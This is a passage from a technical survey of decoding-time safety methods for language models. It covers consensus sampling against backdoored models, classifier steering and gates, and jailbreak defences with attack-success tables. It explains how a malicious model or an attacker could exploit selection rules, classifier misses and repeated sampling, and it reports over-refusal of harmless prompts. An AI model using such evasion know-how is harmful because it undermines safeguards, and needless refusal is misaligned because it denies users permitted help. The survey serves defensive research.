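4. If no round accepts a response, abstain.

Suppose there are three models, s is 2, and the models give an ordinary response probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The two smallest probabilities average 0.025 and all three average 0.03, so the program accepts the response 83% of the time. Then suppose someone has tampered with one model so that it gives a harmful response a probability of 0.5, while the other two give it 0.0001. The two smallest now average 0.0001 and all three average 0.167, so the two low probabilities almost always block the response, and the program accepts it only 0.06% of the time.

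The theorem holds for every prompt and for any set of responses that someone might consider unsafe:

chance of an unsafe response ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models

A model's risk is its chance of producing an unsafe response. In one round, the chance of drawing a given response is the average of the k models' probabilities for it. Multiplying by the acceptance probability cancels this average and leaves the average of the s smallest probabilities. This is at most the average probability that the s safest models give the response, since no choice of s models can have a lower average than the s smallest values. Summing over all unsafe responses, the chance of releasing one in a single round is at most the average risk of the s safest models. Allowing R rounds multiplies this chance by at most R.

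A plain mixture of three models releases unsafe text at least a third of the time if one of them always produces it. Consensus sampling avoids this by abstaining if it accepts no response in R rounds. This happens with probability (1 − Z)^R, where Z is the chance that a round accepts a response. If two of the three models are safe, Z is at least half their overlap, which is the sum, over all responses, of the smaller of their two probabilities. With an overlap of 0.2 and 20 rounds, the program abstains at most 12% of the time, and its risk is at most 20 times that of the safe models. That increase matters little if their risk is one in a million, but a lot if it is 1%, because the bound is then 20%.

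Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts. Two sources sampled normally from an image model, and a third hid a made-up credit card number in ordinary-looking images. A mixture of the three would release such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling released none, though with only 30 prompts the 95% confidence interval for its unsafe rate extends to 12%. Its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. The attack was also easy to catch, because the third source gave its own images a probability of one and all others zero.

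Long text is harder because two good chatbots rarely assign similar probabilities to the same 300-word answer. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap may shrink exponentially with length. They expect more overlap for yes-or-no decisions and tightly specified outputs such as chemical formulas. They also think the method works better against backdoors, which an attacker would have to plant in several models, than against jailbreak prompts, which often work on many models at once. If most of the models comply with a dangerous request, the combined system can comply too without violating the bound.

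*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that never abstains. After R failed rounds, it chooses one of the rejected responses, and its bound therefore has an extra term:

chance of an unsafe response ≤ R × average risk + (1 − Z)^R × ρ

Here ρ is the chance that this final choice is unsafe. The paper treats the extra term as negligible because (1 − Z)^R shrinks as R grows. But if Z is 0.001, as it could easily be for long text, (1 − Z)^R is still 0.99 after ten rounds, and the bound is little better than ρ. A malicious model could also exploit the rule for the final choice. When R is no larger than s, all the rejected responses remain eligible, and the rule favours the one with the highest total probability from the k − s models that give it the most. With three models and s equal to 2, this total is the highest probability any single model gives the response, so a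 malicious model could get its own response chosen by giving it a probability near one. The paper reports better safety and usefulness than consensus sampling in experiments, but its proof guarantees little in the cases where consensus sampling would have abstained.

### Staying close to a trusted model

Some methods need only one trusted model and limit how far the output can depart from it. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, use a small guide model trained only on text about permitted subjects. A large model writes a response of n tokens, and the program accepts it only if

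large model's probability ≤ 2^(kn) × guide's probability

where k sets how much the two may differ per token. After T rejections, the program abstains. No accepted response can therefore have a probability above 2^(kn) × T × the guide's probability, for any prompt at all. Attackers cannot weaken this limit by rewording the prompt, because the guide never sees it.

Suppose k is 5 and the guide gives the tokens of an off-topic response an average probability of 1/256. Each token then lowers the limit by a factor of 8, so with one try, the chance of producing a particular 20-token response is below one in 10^18. If the average is 1/16, as it might be for a response on a permitted subject, the limit is above one, so it has no effect.

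Emde and colleagues tested this on medical questions. Without the restriction, the large model scored 73.4% on a benchmark. When the probability of each off-topic response in a test set was limited to one in 100,000, the score fell to 66.7%, and with a limit of one in 10 billion it fell to 47.7%. These limits apply to each response separately. There may be millions of ways to word the same harmful instructions, so the total chance of producing one of them could be much larger than the limit. The guide also scores the response without the question, so "Once a year" is acceptable tax advice even if the user asked how often to shower. Emde and colleagues say the method can probably keep a model on topic but not align it, because a weak guide may not distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings.

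*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea at every token to stop a model from copying copyrighted books. It pairs a capable "risky" model with a "safe" one trained only on openly licensed text. At each step, it uses the distribution closest to the risky model's, subject to a budget for divergence from the safe model's. This distribution is a logarithmic pool of the two models, with weights that depend on the budget. Divergences at successive steps add up, so if the step budgets total at most K, the expected divergence of the whole response is at most K.

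When the budget runs out, the program samples from the safe model, so it never needs to refuse. Unused budget carries over to later steps. The program also starts with less budget if the prompt looks like something the risky model has memorised, because copying tends to begin early in a response. With a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 70B as the risky one, He and colleagues removed at least 75% of the difference in copying between the two. At that level, 53% of the factual claims in generated biographies were correct, compared with 9% for the safe model alone, and generation took 1.1 times as long as with Llama alone.

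The guarantee works better against copying than against harmful advice. The smallest budget in the experiments was 0.1 per token for 200 tokens, or K = 20. If K is measured with natural logarithms, a group of responses with a total probability of e^−20 under the safe model, about two in a billion, could become certain under the combined system. A long passage from a novel is far less likely than that under a model that has never seen the book. But harmful advice can take so many forms that their total probability under the safe model may well be higher. The guarantee would then not rule out the combined system giving that advice every time.

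*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) uses data to set the permitted distance from a safe policy, instead of leaving it to the developer. The method limits how many times more likely any response can be than under the safe policy. If the limit is ten, the risk is at most ten times the safe policy's. Calibration on the safe policy's past outputs often justifies a looser limit, because it shows which outputs caused violations. Rejection sampling enforces the limit, and the average rate of violations stays below a target that the user chooses. This requires a policy already known to be safe and conditions that do not change after calibration, so the guarantee does not cover attackers who use new kinds of prompts.

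### Guarantees that depend on a cost model or guard

A trusted model that is both safe and useful is hard to find for general harm, so other methods rely on a scoring model. In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) add up the costs that a harm model assigns to the text so far and set a budget for the total. They prove that the best policy stays within this budget *almost surely* (with probability one).

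The argument depends on an infinite penalty for exceeding the budget. Any chance of exceeding it makes a policy's expected penalty infinite, so if the best policy's expected penalty is finite, that policy has zero chance of exceeding the budget. This assumes that such a policy exists and that the program finds it. In practice, the system, *InferenceGuard*, uses a large finite penalty and searches among sampled blocks of text, sometimes with a small trained network to predict how they will end. If it finds no safe block, it bars the tokens that failed at each position and samples again.

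InferenceGuard stayed within the budget on 91% of test prompts with Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and on all of them with the safety-trained Beaver-7B. The 9% of failures with Alpaca show how far a practical search can fall short of "almost surely". The same harm model guided the search and measured the result, so even the 100% result shows only that this model's total harm score stayed within the budget. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work.

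*C-SafeGen* calculates an upper limit on average risk, where risk is the guard's own probability that a response is unsafe. It calculates this limit from the average risk on a set of calibration prompts, and the limit applies to new prompts from the same source. For example, with 1,000 calibration prompts and an average of 5%, one of its two formulas gives a limit of 6.9% at 95% confidence. In experiments with attack suffixes added to harmful requests, backtracking over rejected claims produced lower risk than drawing ten complete responses and keeping the safest, and it took about 7 seconds per response instead of more than 40. The attackers had optimised these suffixes against the generator rather than the guard.

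If backtracking stalls, C-SafeGen randomly alters the generator's stored internal state to get more varied text, which may help it escape from a bad passage. More backtracking does not always help, however. In a code-testing task, *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) found that token-by-token rejection with backtracking gave more accuracy for the computation it used than choosing the best of several blocks. But much larger backtracking settings sometimes lowered accuracy, perhaps because rewriting more text gave the generator more chances to make mistakes.

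C-SafeGen also includes a theorem that backtracking reproduces the conditioned distribution exactly, but this is false in general. Suppose a response has two claims, and the generator is equally likely to open with A or B, both of which the guard accepts. The guard then accepts 10% of second claims after A and 90% after B. In the conditioned distribution, A opens 10% of responses. But the algorithm redraws only the rejected second claim, so A still opens 50% of its responses. The same local normalisation distorts the distribution when tokens are masked to fit a grammar.

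### From the classifier's verdict to actual harm

The calculation for the dangerous prompt shows why a guarantee about the classifier's verdict can be misleading. If the system resamples until the classifier accepts a response, the classifier rejects none of the released responses, yet 98% of them are harmful. Calibrating on the classifier's own scores limits only the harm it flags, not the harm it misses. As a system searches harder for text that passes, the classifier's mistakes account for more of the remaining harm.

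The theorem for consensus sampling does concern harm, because it covers any set of unsafe responses, including responses whose harm no classifier can detect. But it assumes that some of the models are safe. The safety floor for value-filtered decoding also concerns harm, but it holds only if the safety values are exact.

A developer can put an upper limit on the actual rate of harmful responses by having people label the finished system's outputs. If they find no harmful response among 3,000 independent samples, the true rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, assuming the labels are correct. This limit again applies only to prompts like those in the sample, so it doesn't cover an attacker who finds a prompt with a high unsafe share or a kind of harmful text that the classifier misses.

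### Using a veto and a gate together

A veto inside the sampler is most useful when the generator can produce good answers but often produces bad ones. If 60% of responses to a legitimate question are unsafe, the gate gives a safe answer only 39% of the time, while an accurate veto does so 93% of the time. A gate is most useful when the generator can produce almost no safe answers, because the gate doesn't have to find one.

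Combining steering with a gate works only if the two use different classifiers. If they use the same one and the steering is accurate, every response already passes the gate, and 98% of responses to the most dangerous prompt are still harmful. The next table assumes accurate steering and two classifiers that have the same error rates as before and make errors independently.

| System | Prompt with 60% unsafe responses | Prompt with 99.9% unsafe responses |
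|---|---|---|
| Both classifiers as gates, one try | 0.15% unsafe, 38% safe answers | 0.25% unsafe, 0.1% safe answers |
| One steers, the other is the gate | 0.36% unsafe, 91% safe answers | 4.9% unsafe, 1.9% safe answers |

Steering more than doubles the number of safe answers to the first prompt and adds little harm. On the second prompt, it releases about 20 times as much harmful text as the two gates and produces hardly any safe answers. A sensible design would therefore steer on most prompts but refuse immediately when the prompt's estimated safety value is very low. That estimate has to be accurate for rare, dangerous prompts, where calibration data are scarcest and attackers have the most reason to look for errors.

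## Measuring fluency, fairness and refusals on ordinary prompts

Most chatbot users never ask for anything dangerous, but a reweighting system also adjusts the token probabilities in the responses they get. Before release, a developer should check for four kinds of damage.

| Damage | What a user sees | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Lost fluency | Repetition, abrupt changes of subject, sentences that avoid the obvious word | Perplexity, variety of phrases, human ratings |
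| Lost ability | Wrong answers to ordinary questions | Accuracy on standard tasks |
| Uneven quality | Worse replies in some dialects or on some topics | The same tests, split by group |
| Over-refusal | Refusals or vague replies to harmless questions | Answers to harmless prompts that look dangerous |

### How high strength breaks sentences

Words that hold a sentence together, such as "of", usually indicate little about safety or sentiment, so they get middling scores. *Air-Decoding* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from steering towards positive sentiment. After "The painting", a language model trained on positive text gives "good" a probability of 0.1 and "of" 0.03, while a model trained on negative text gives them 0.01 and 0.05. From these probabilities, GeDi's formula scores "good" at 0.91 and "of" at 0.375, although "The painting good" is ungrammatical.

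At a strength of 1, the classifier's preference for "good" over "of" does little harm. Suppose the generator makes "of" 2,000 times as likely as "good". Each unit of strength multiplies the odds of "good" by 2.4, the ratio of the two classifier scores. If these were the only two options, the chance of "good" would be 0.1% at a strength of 1, 4% at 5, 37% at 8 and 95% at 12. A developer who tested strengths only up to 5 would see almost no damage and could easily miss that the output breaks down at strengths not much higher.

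Zhong and colleagues call this sudden loss of fluency above a critical strength *attribute collapse*. They compared the 200 most likely tokens after steering with the top 200 from each of the generator and the classifier. At high strength, only about 1% of the steered tokens were on both other lists, so the sampler had very few options that were both fluent and positive.

Zhong and colleagues fix this by replacing each probability p from the positive and negative models with −1/ln(p) before calculating the scores. This narrows the gap between "good" and "of" to 0.67 against 0.46. The overlap rose to about 10%, and perplexity stayed stable as strength increased. The two-word example can't fully explain this success. The change would only raise the strength at which "good" overtakes "of" from about 9 to about 20, and the experiments used strengths of up to 140. They leave the fundamental reason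 to future research.

They also compared several methods on GPT-2 Medium, with three people rating the fluency of 100 texts.

| Method | Texts with the intended sentiment | Perplexity | Human fluency rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 69% | 35 | 3.56 |
| DExperts | 95% | 52 | 3.02 |
| GeDi | 94% | 170 | 2.60 |
| Air-Decoding | 97% | 27 | 3.96 |

In Zhong and colleagues' comparison, GeDi and DExperts controlled sentiment equally well, but GeDi's text had more than three times the perplexity. Krause and colleagues had reported that GeDi made GPT-2 less toxic without sacrificing linguistic quality. They used a larger GPT-2, always took the most likely token and penalised repetition. Zhong and colleagues instead sampled from the top 200 tokens, which gives unlikely words more chances to appear. A fluency result may therefore not hold under different sampling settings.

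Perplexity can also miss repetition, because repetitive text is easy to predict. Counting distinct three-word sequences helps detect it. Air-Decoding's fluent text scored 0.78 on this measure, making it less varied than DExperts' text, which scored 0.85. Neither measure detects when fluent text avoids a necessary word. If a classifier penalises "breast", a reply about cancer screening might refer to "the chest area" throughout, and only a reader who sees the question will notice the problem.

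Steering can also make a model worse at tasks unrelated to safety. *SafeDecoding* subtracts the generator's token probabilities from those of a safety-tuned model, then adds a multiple of the difference to the generator's probabilities. Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, measured its effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell from 81.5% to 68.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 93.2% to 82.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 21.5% to 10.5% for Vicuna-7B. Because SafeDecoding adds to probabilities instead of multiplying them, the losses from multiplication could be larger or smaller.

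When Shen and colleagues varied the strength, no fixed value gave both high safety and high accuracy. Their method sets the strength to 0.9 for prompts that the generator rates as risky and 0.1 for the rest, and it intervenes only after the two models have disagreed enough over recent tokens. With this method, Llama's accuracy was 78.8%.

### Two studies of detoxification from 2021

A good average can hide serious damage to particular groups. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested three ways to make a 1.4-billion-parameter model less toxic: removing toxic documents from its training data, steering it with PPLM, and filtering its output. The filter sampled up to four continuations and kept the first that a classifier rated clean, or the least toxic if none was. The researchers scored the results with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity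 classifier. For non-toxic prompts, the share with at least one toxic continuation out of 25 fell from 44% to 25% with PPLM, 5% with the output filter, and 1% with all three methods combined.

Human raters agreed that toxicity had fallen, but after strong detoxification, they judged most of the continuations that Perspective still rated above 0.75 to be non-toxic. For the model with the most heavily filtered training data, 30% of the continuations scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

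Suppose a scorer flags 1,000 texts, of which 800 are toxic and 200 are harmless texts that mention a minority group. If detoxification removes 95% of the toxic texts and half of the harmless ones, 40 toxic texts and 100 harmless ones remain. False alarms have risen from 20% of the flagged texts to 71%, although the scorer hasn't changed. Lowering the score further would then mostly remove harmless text.

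Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, examined which groups detoxification harms. They detoxified GPT-2 Medium by fine-tuning, PPLM, GeDi and output filtering. For the first three, they measured the detoxified system's perplexity on tweets written by people. High perplexity here means the system has become less able to produce or continue such text. The tweets included non-toxic ones in African American English, versions of the same tweets in White-aligned English, and a separate set that mentioned minority identities.

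PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on tweets mentioning minorities. Without steering, perplexity on African American English was about three times as high as on White-aligned English. At GeDi's strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high as on White-aligned English. For their main comparison, Xu and colleagues lowered GeDi's strength from the recommended 30 to 0.3 because 30 made perplexity nearly infinite.

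They also gave each system the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect. Crowdworkers compared each system's continuations with those from the original GPT-2. Every method reduced toxicity, but more than 80% of the raters found GeDi's continuations less relevant. Raters preferred GeDi on relevance only half as often for African American English prompts as for White-aligned ones. One of GeDi's continuations was "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

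Xu and colleagues trace the bias to the labels. Annotators unfamiliar with African American English often mark it as toxic, and many truly toxic comments are aimed at minorities, so a classifier learns to associate both the dialect and the names of minority groups with toxicity. Part of the general loss in quality probably came from training on forum comments and testing on tweets. The models were small by current standards, so we can infer little about a modern chatbot from the exact ratios, but the cause still applies to any system whose classifier learned from biased labels.

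Average perplexity is a poor test for this bias. Welbl and colleagues prove that an output filter that accepts at least a fraction ε of texts can raise the loss per token (the logarithm of perplexity) of an n-token text by at most ln(1/ε)/n. If a filter makes every 100-token text about women 100 times rarer, the loss on those texts rises by only 0.046 per token, a 5% increase in perplexity. The same calculation applies to reweighting if it lowers the probability of a whole text by the same factor. A small perplexity gap between groups is therefore only weak evidence of fairness, though a large gap does strongly suggest bias.

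### Selecting for the classifier's mistakes

Nobody was attacking the systems in either study. The sampler itself searched for text that the classifier scored highly, whether or not the scores were correct. As a result, harmless text becomes rare when the classifier scores it too low, and harmful text still gets through when the classifier scores it too high.

Using the guiding classifier as the judge hides both errors. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 responses, of which 100 are harmful. The classifier gives high scores to 10 of the harmful responses and low scores to 50 of the harmless ones, and those 50 are all in the same dialect. If steering removes everything with a low score, 10 harmful responses and 850 harmless ones remain. The same classifier would rate all 860 as safe and everything removed as unsafe, even though about 1.2% of the remaining responses are harmful and steering has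 removed 50 harmless responses in one dialect.

Using a second classifier to evaluate outputs is an improvement only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Welbl and colleagues filtered outputs with one classifier and evaluated them with another, Perspective, but both were trained on people's ratings of online comments and probably shared some biases. After the strictest filtering of training data, Perspective classified at least one continuation as toxic for 22% of prompts in African American English and 14% in White-aligned English. Human raters gave average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, a difference well within the margin of error. Their ratings showed no sign of the gap in Perspective's results, although they rated only 100 continuations for each combination of model and dialect and could have missed a small difference.

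### When steering produces a refusal

Reweighting can only choose among responses the generator might already write. Suppose a user asks how to kill a process on a computer, and the classifier misreads the word "kill" as a sign of harm. The classifier scores a direct answer at 0.2, a vague one at 0.6 and a refusal at 0.99. It also scores an unrelated word at 0.99, because it doesn't measure relevance.

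Two generators both open with a direct answer 97% of the time and an unrelated word 0.01% of the time. The first, a chatbot with safety training, refuses 0.99% of the time and is vague 2% of the time. The second has no safety training, never refuses, and is vague 2.99% of the time.

| Generator | Strength | Direct answer | Vague answer | Refusal | Unrelated word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained | 1 | 90% | 5.6% | 4.5% | 0.05% |
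| Safety-trained | 5 | 2.7% | 14% | 83% | 0.8% |
| Safety-trained | 30 | 0% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| No safety training | 1 | 91% | 8.5% | 0% | 0.05% |
| No safety training | 5 | 11% | 85% | 0% | 3.5% |
| No safety training | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The same classifier, applied at the same strength, can therefore produce a refusal from one generator and a broken sentence from another. This may be why the GPT-2 experiments produced so much incoherent text, while recent chatbots often refuse in tests. A developer who tests on a base model before moving to a chatbot could miss the refusals.

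### Over-refusal in recent tests

Ordinary benchmarks rarely reveal this problem. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested safety defences for diffusion language models, which don't have to write from left to right. Two of the defences refused fewer than 1% of standard science, mathematics and coding questions, but they raised the refusal rate on XSTest by 8 and 16 percentage points. XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts with alarming words or topics and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. *CourtGuard* (2026) explains that XSTest pairs questions that share such words but differ in intent, so a classifier that relies on keywords will do badly.

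Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) report the clearest recent measurement for a decoding-time method in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*. They ran SafeDecoding on Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 2 and classified the responses by a majority vote of three guard models.

| Prompts | Harmless prompts answered, plain sampling | Harmless prompts answered, SafeDecoding | Harmful prompts refused, plain sampling | Harmful prompts refused, SafeDecoding |
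|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 89% | 56% | 91% | 98% |
| WildJailbreak | 93% | 71% | 72% | 93% |
| JailbreakBench | 88% | 34% | 86% | 99.7% |

SafeDecoding changed only the first two tokens of each response, but this turned many answers into refusals. The high temperature and a safety expert built on an earlier version of Llama may have affected the results. By contrast, Shen and colleagues found that SafeDecoding barely changed Llama 3.1's error rate on XSTest (15.6% before, 14.9% after), but raised Vicuna's from 14% to 25% and Qwen3's from 13.6% to 22%. Their error rate seems to count both refusals of harmless prompts and answers to harmful ones, so a drop in one could offset a rise in the other.

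More selective steering can also make answers to harmless prompts less useful. With Shen and colleagues' method, the score for useful answers on FalseReject, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, fell from 79 to 65 for Vicuna, from 22 to 16.5 for Llama and from 60 to 45 for Qwen3. These figures don't support their conclusion that the method makes responses safer without increasing false refusals.

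Some methods do much better. *Toward Stable Value Alignment* (2026) guides generation with a separate module that includes a classifier, and false refusals on XSTest rose only from 14.8% to 16.4%. That is four more refusals out of 250 prompts, too few to show a reliable increase. By contrast, *Safe Transformer* (2026) builds a yes-or-no safety decision into the model. Its model refused 99.5% of the unsafe XSTest prompts but answered only 32% of the safe ones, and it refused to explain how to kill a Python process. This method doesn't reweight tokens, but a steering classifier that relied on the same surface cues would make the same mistakes.

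Counting refusals takes care because their wording varies. At a temperature of 1, 76% of Qwen2.5-7B's refusals of harmful prompts began with a standard phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't". At a temperature of 2, Howard and colleagues found that only 51% did, so a program that searches for standard phrases would miss about half of them. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) instead has a language model classify each response, and counts as a refusal any polite explanation that redirects the user. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) also counts partial refusals, which include some content but withhold most of the help. Partial refusals are especially important in tests of reweighting because a vague answer may contain no words of refusal.

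### Training the generator to avoid borderline text

One remedy changes the generator so that the classifier has fewer difficult cases. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, developed *Boundary Guidance* for systems with an output gate. If a calibrated classifier gives a response a 50% chance of being unsafe, the gate will be wrong half the time whether it blocks the response or releases it. At 5% or 95%, it can be right 95% of the time. Ball and Haupt therefore fine-tune the generator by reinforcement learning to maximise

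u + |t − 0.5|

where u is a reward model's score for the response and t is the guard's probability that it is unsafe. The second term is largest when the response is either clearly safe or clearly unsafe.

The four trained models had between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, with Llama Guard 2 as the guard and GPT-4.1 as a separate judge. Harmfulness fell for all four. For Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 0.19 to 0.04, while helpfulness barely changed (2.72 to 2.75). The 14-billion-parameter model became slightly less helpful, but the change was not statistically significant.

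The method can also teach a model to refuse everything, since refusals easily get a clearly safe score. When Ball and Haupt removed u from the reward, the smallest model refused almost every prompt. Its helpfulness on harmless prompts fell from 3.14 to 1.24, on a scale where 1 means an outright refusal. Using a weaker guard, ShieldGemma-2B, caused a similar problem for Qwen2.5-7B, whose overall helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10. Each result comes from a single training run on responses of at most 96 tokens.

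Ball and Haupt did not test reweighting, and their reward would need to change for it. A gate can block clearly unsafe text, but reweighting cannot when every candidate scores equally badly. Even with a gate, a variant that rewarded clearly unsafe responses to unsafe prompts increased harmfulness for three of the four models, because the gate missed some of those responses. Rewarding only clearly safe and helpful responses would make more sense for reweighting. Ball and Haupt also warn that their method may produce more of the text on which the classifier is confident but wrong, so it still needs an independent judge.

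### A short test protocol

1. Run the generator with and without steering on the same prompts, at the sampling settings planned for release. Include strengths above the planned one, to see how close it is to a collapse in fluency.
2. Use paired prompts. Some pairs should share alarming words but differ in intent, as in XSTest. Others should ask the same thing in two dialects, or change only the group that the question mentions.
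3. Check any new "harmless" prompts before using them. *DDOR* (2026) has several models interpret each request, infer the user's intent and assess the likely consequences, because some prompts written to look dangerous turn out to be dangerous.
4. Add ordinary tasks with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and measure accuracy as well as refusals.
5. Choose a judge that played no part in steering and, if possible, learned from different labels. Have it sort responses into full answers, partial or vague answers, refusals and broken text.
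6. Measure how similar each steered response is to an unsteered one, as Einbinder and colleagues did, and use the similarity between two unsteered responses as a baseline.
7. Ask people to rate a sample without telling them which system wrote each response. Include raters who know the dialects in the test. Welbl and colleagues chose extra texts with high toxicity scores, which are rare after detoxification, and then weighted the ratings to correct for this.
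8. Report every result by dialect and topic, and set the acceptable loss for the worst-affected group before looking at the results. If the refusal rate is 15%, its standard error is 2.3 percentage points with 250 prompts but 5 points with 50, so each group needs a few hundred prompts to reveal a modest difference.

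## Testing against people who try to defeat the system

Attackers search for the classifier mistakes that ordinary users run into only by accident. An error rate measured on a fixed set of prompts is therefore weak evidence of how often a determined person could get harmful text out of the system.

### What an attacker can change

An attack can make the generator more likely to write something unsafe, make the classifier more likely to miss it, or both. The table applies the earlier formulas for gates and resampling to a classifier that wrongly rejects 2% of safe responses. The gate refuses after one try, and the reweighting has perfect lookahead.

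| What the attack changes | Unsafe share of the generator's responses | Classifier's miss rate | Unsafe text from the gate | Unsafe text from reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Generator only | 90% | 5% | 4.5% | 31% |
| Classifier only | 10% | 50% | 5% | 5.4% |
| Both | 90% | 50% | 45% | 82% |

The classifier's miss rate limits how much unsafe text gets through a gate but not how much a reweighting system produces, which is why the earlier figures for the most dangerous prompt were 5% with the gate and 98% with reweighting. An attacker therefore has to fool the classifier to defeat a gate, but may only need to manipulate the generator to defeat reweighting.

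Reweighting also relies on the classifier to predict how the generator will continue a prefix, and a jailbreak can make that prediction wrong. The classifier learned from how the generator usually continues, which a jailbreak changes. For example, an opening that led to a refusal half the time in training may almost never lead to one under attack. A gate that scores the finished response avoids this problem, though both designs suffer if the classifier's calibration breaks down on jailbreak prompts, as WildGuard's did.

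Because sampling is random, an attacker can also repeat a prompt. With the generator-only attack in the table, the chance of at least one unsafe response passes 50% after 2 attempts against reweighting and after 16 against the gate.

### Three defences and their formulas

*TrajGuard* (2026) groups SafeDecoding with several similar methods as reweighting defences. Most of them compare language models, as DExperts does, instead of using a classifier's score. Their formulas differ more than one would expect from the shared label.

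Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, observed that when a jailbreak makes "Sure" the most likely opening, words that begin a refusal usually remain among the top candidates. They fine-tune a copy of the generator, the expert, on at most 72 refusals. For each of the first two tokens, the program keeps only candidates that rank highly with both models and gives each one the value

p + α(p′ − p)

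where p is the generator's probability, p′ is the expert's and α is 3. It then rescales the values. From the third token on, the generator writes alone.

This rule adds probabilities. With α between 0 and 1, it would be a weighted average, and the expert couldn't veto a token. With α at 3, it equals 3p′ − 2p, which is negative for any token whose probability under the expert is less than two-thirds of its probability under the generator. A probability can't be negative, so the sampler has to drop the token. Suppose the generator gives "Sure" 0.90 and "I" 0.05, and the expert gives them 0.30 and 0.60. The result is −0.90 for "Sure" and 1.70 for "I", so the sampler drops "Sure".

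*SafeInfer* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2024) uses a harmful model, fine-tuned on about 100 harmful questions and answers, instead of a safe one. It gives each candidate the value p − 0.99c, where p is the candidate's probability under the generator. To get c, it takes the larger of the candidate's probabilities under the two models, then rescales these numbers to sum to one. If the two models give the same probabilities, every value is 1% of p, and rescaling restores the generator's distribution. If the generator gives "Sure" 0.60 and "Sorry" 0.40 while the harmful model gives them 0.95 and 0.05, the value for "Sure" is about −0.10, so only "Sorry" remains a candidate. SafeInfer also adds a fixed vector, computed from examples of safe answers, to the generator's hidden state.

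SecDecoding is the only one of the three that multiplies. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SecDecoding*, run two small models, one with extra safety training, and add the difference between their logits to the generator's logits. This is the DExperts rule with a strength that changes at every token:

strength = 10 × (1 − e^(−10d)) × e^(−0.05(t − 1))

Here t is the token's position, and d is the total difference between the small models' probabilities for a list of words that often signal refusal or agreement. On a harmless prompt the two models' probabilities are nearly equal, and a d of 0.01 gives the first token a strength of about 1. A d of 0.3 gives it a strength of 9.5, which divides a token's weight by about 700 if the safer model assigns it half the probability that the other does. By the 50th token, a d of 0.3 gives a strength of only 0.8.

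### How they did against known jailbreaks

This table averages attack success rates over the six attacks in SafeDecoding's tests, the five in SafeInfer's and the seven in SecDecoding's main test.

| Defence | Generator | Success without the defence | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDecoding | Vicuna-7B | 83% | 4% |
| SafeDecoding | Llama 2 7B | 10% | 1% |
| SafeDecoding | Guanaco-7B | 85% | 9% |
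| SafeDecoding | Falcon-7B | 82% | 6% |
| SafeDecoding | Dolphin-Llama2-7B | 92% | 56% |
| SafeInfer | Llama 2 7B | 38% | 3% |
| SecDecoding | Qwen2-7B | 68% | 1% |
| SecDecoding | Qwen2-72B, uncensored | 88% | 8% |
| SecDecoding | Llama 3 8B, uncensored | 63% | 3% |
| SecDecoding | Llama 3 70B, uncensored | 90% | 12% |

The rows can't be used to rank the defences. Attacks on undefended Llama 2 succeeded 10% of the time in one set of tests and 38% in another, so the attacks or the judges must have differed considerably.

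Some of the low figures also come from a crude measure of harm. For SafeDecoding and SecDecoding, a program counted an attack as failed if the response contained a stock refusal phrase, and for SecDecoding it checked only the first 32 tokens. Xu and colleagues report that 31 of 250 responses first refused and then complied, and the program would count these as successful defences. For one attack on Guanaco, the program gave an attack success rate of 2%, but GPT-4 rated the harm of the responses at 2.54 on average, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). SafeInfer's tests used GPT-4 as the judge, which agreed with human experts more than 93% of the time.

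SafeDecoding did badly on Dolphin, a model without safety training, where one attack still succeeded every time. This is probably because such a model seldom ranks a refusal among its top candidates, so the expert has little to amplify. SecDecoding worked better on uncensored models, but an additional set of jailbreaks still succeeded 28% to 44% of the time across its four generators, down from 85% to 97%. Wang and colleagues also ran SafeDecoding, with little tuning of its settings, on the two largest models, where attacks succeeded 79% and 71% of the time.

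SafeInfer's jailbreak tests covered only Llama 2. On Mistral-7B, Banerjee and colleagues asked harmful questions without any jailbreak, and SafeInfer reduced the success rate from 65% to 22% on AdvBench and from 72% to 48% on a set of technology questions. Banerjee and colleagues also tested jailbreaks on their own benchmark, HarmEval, but they had also trained the harmful model on data from HarmEval, so the table uses only the AdvBench results.

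### Refusals and cost

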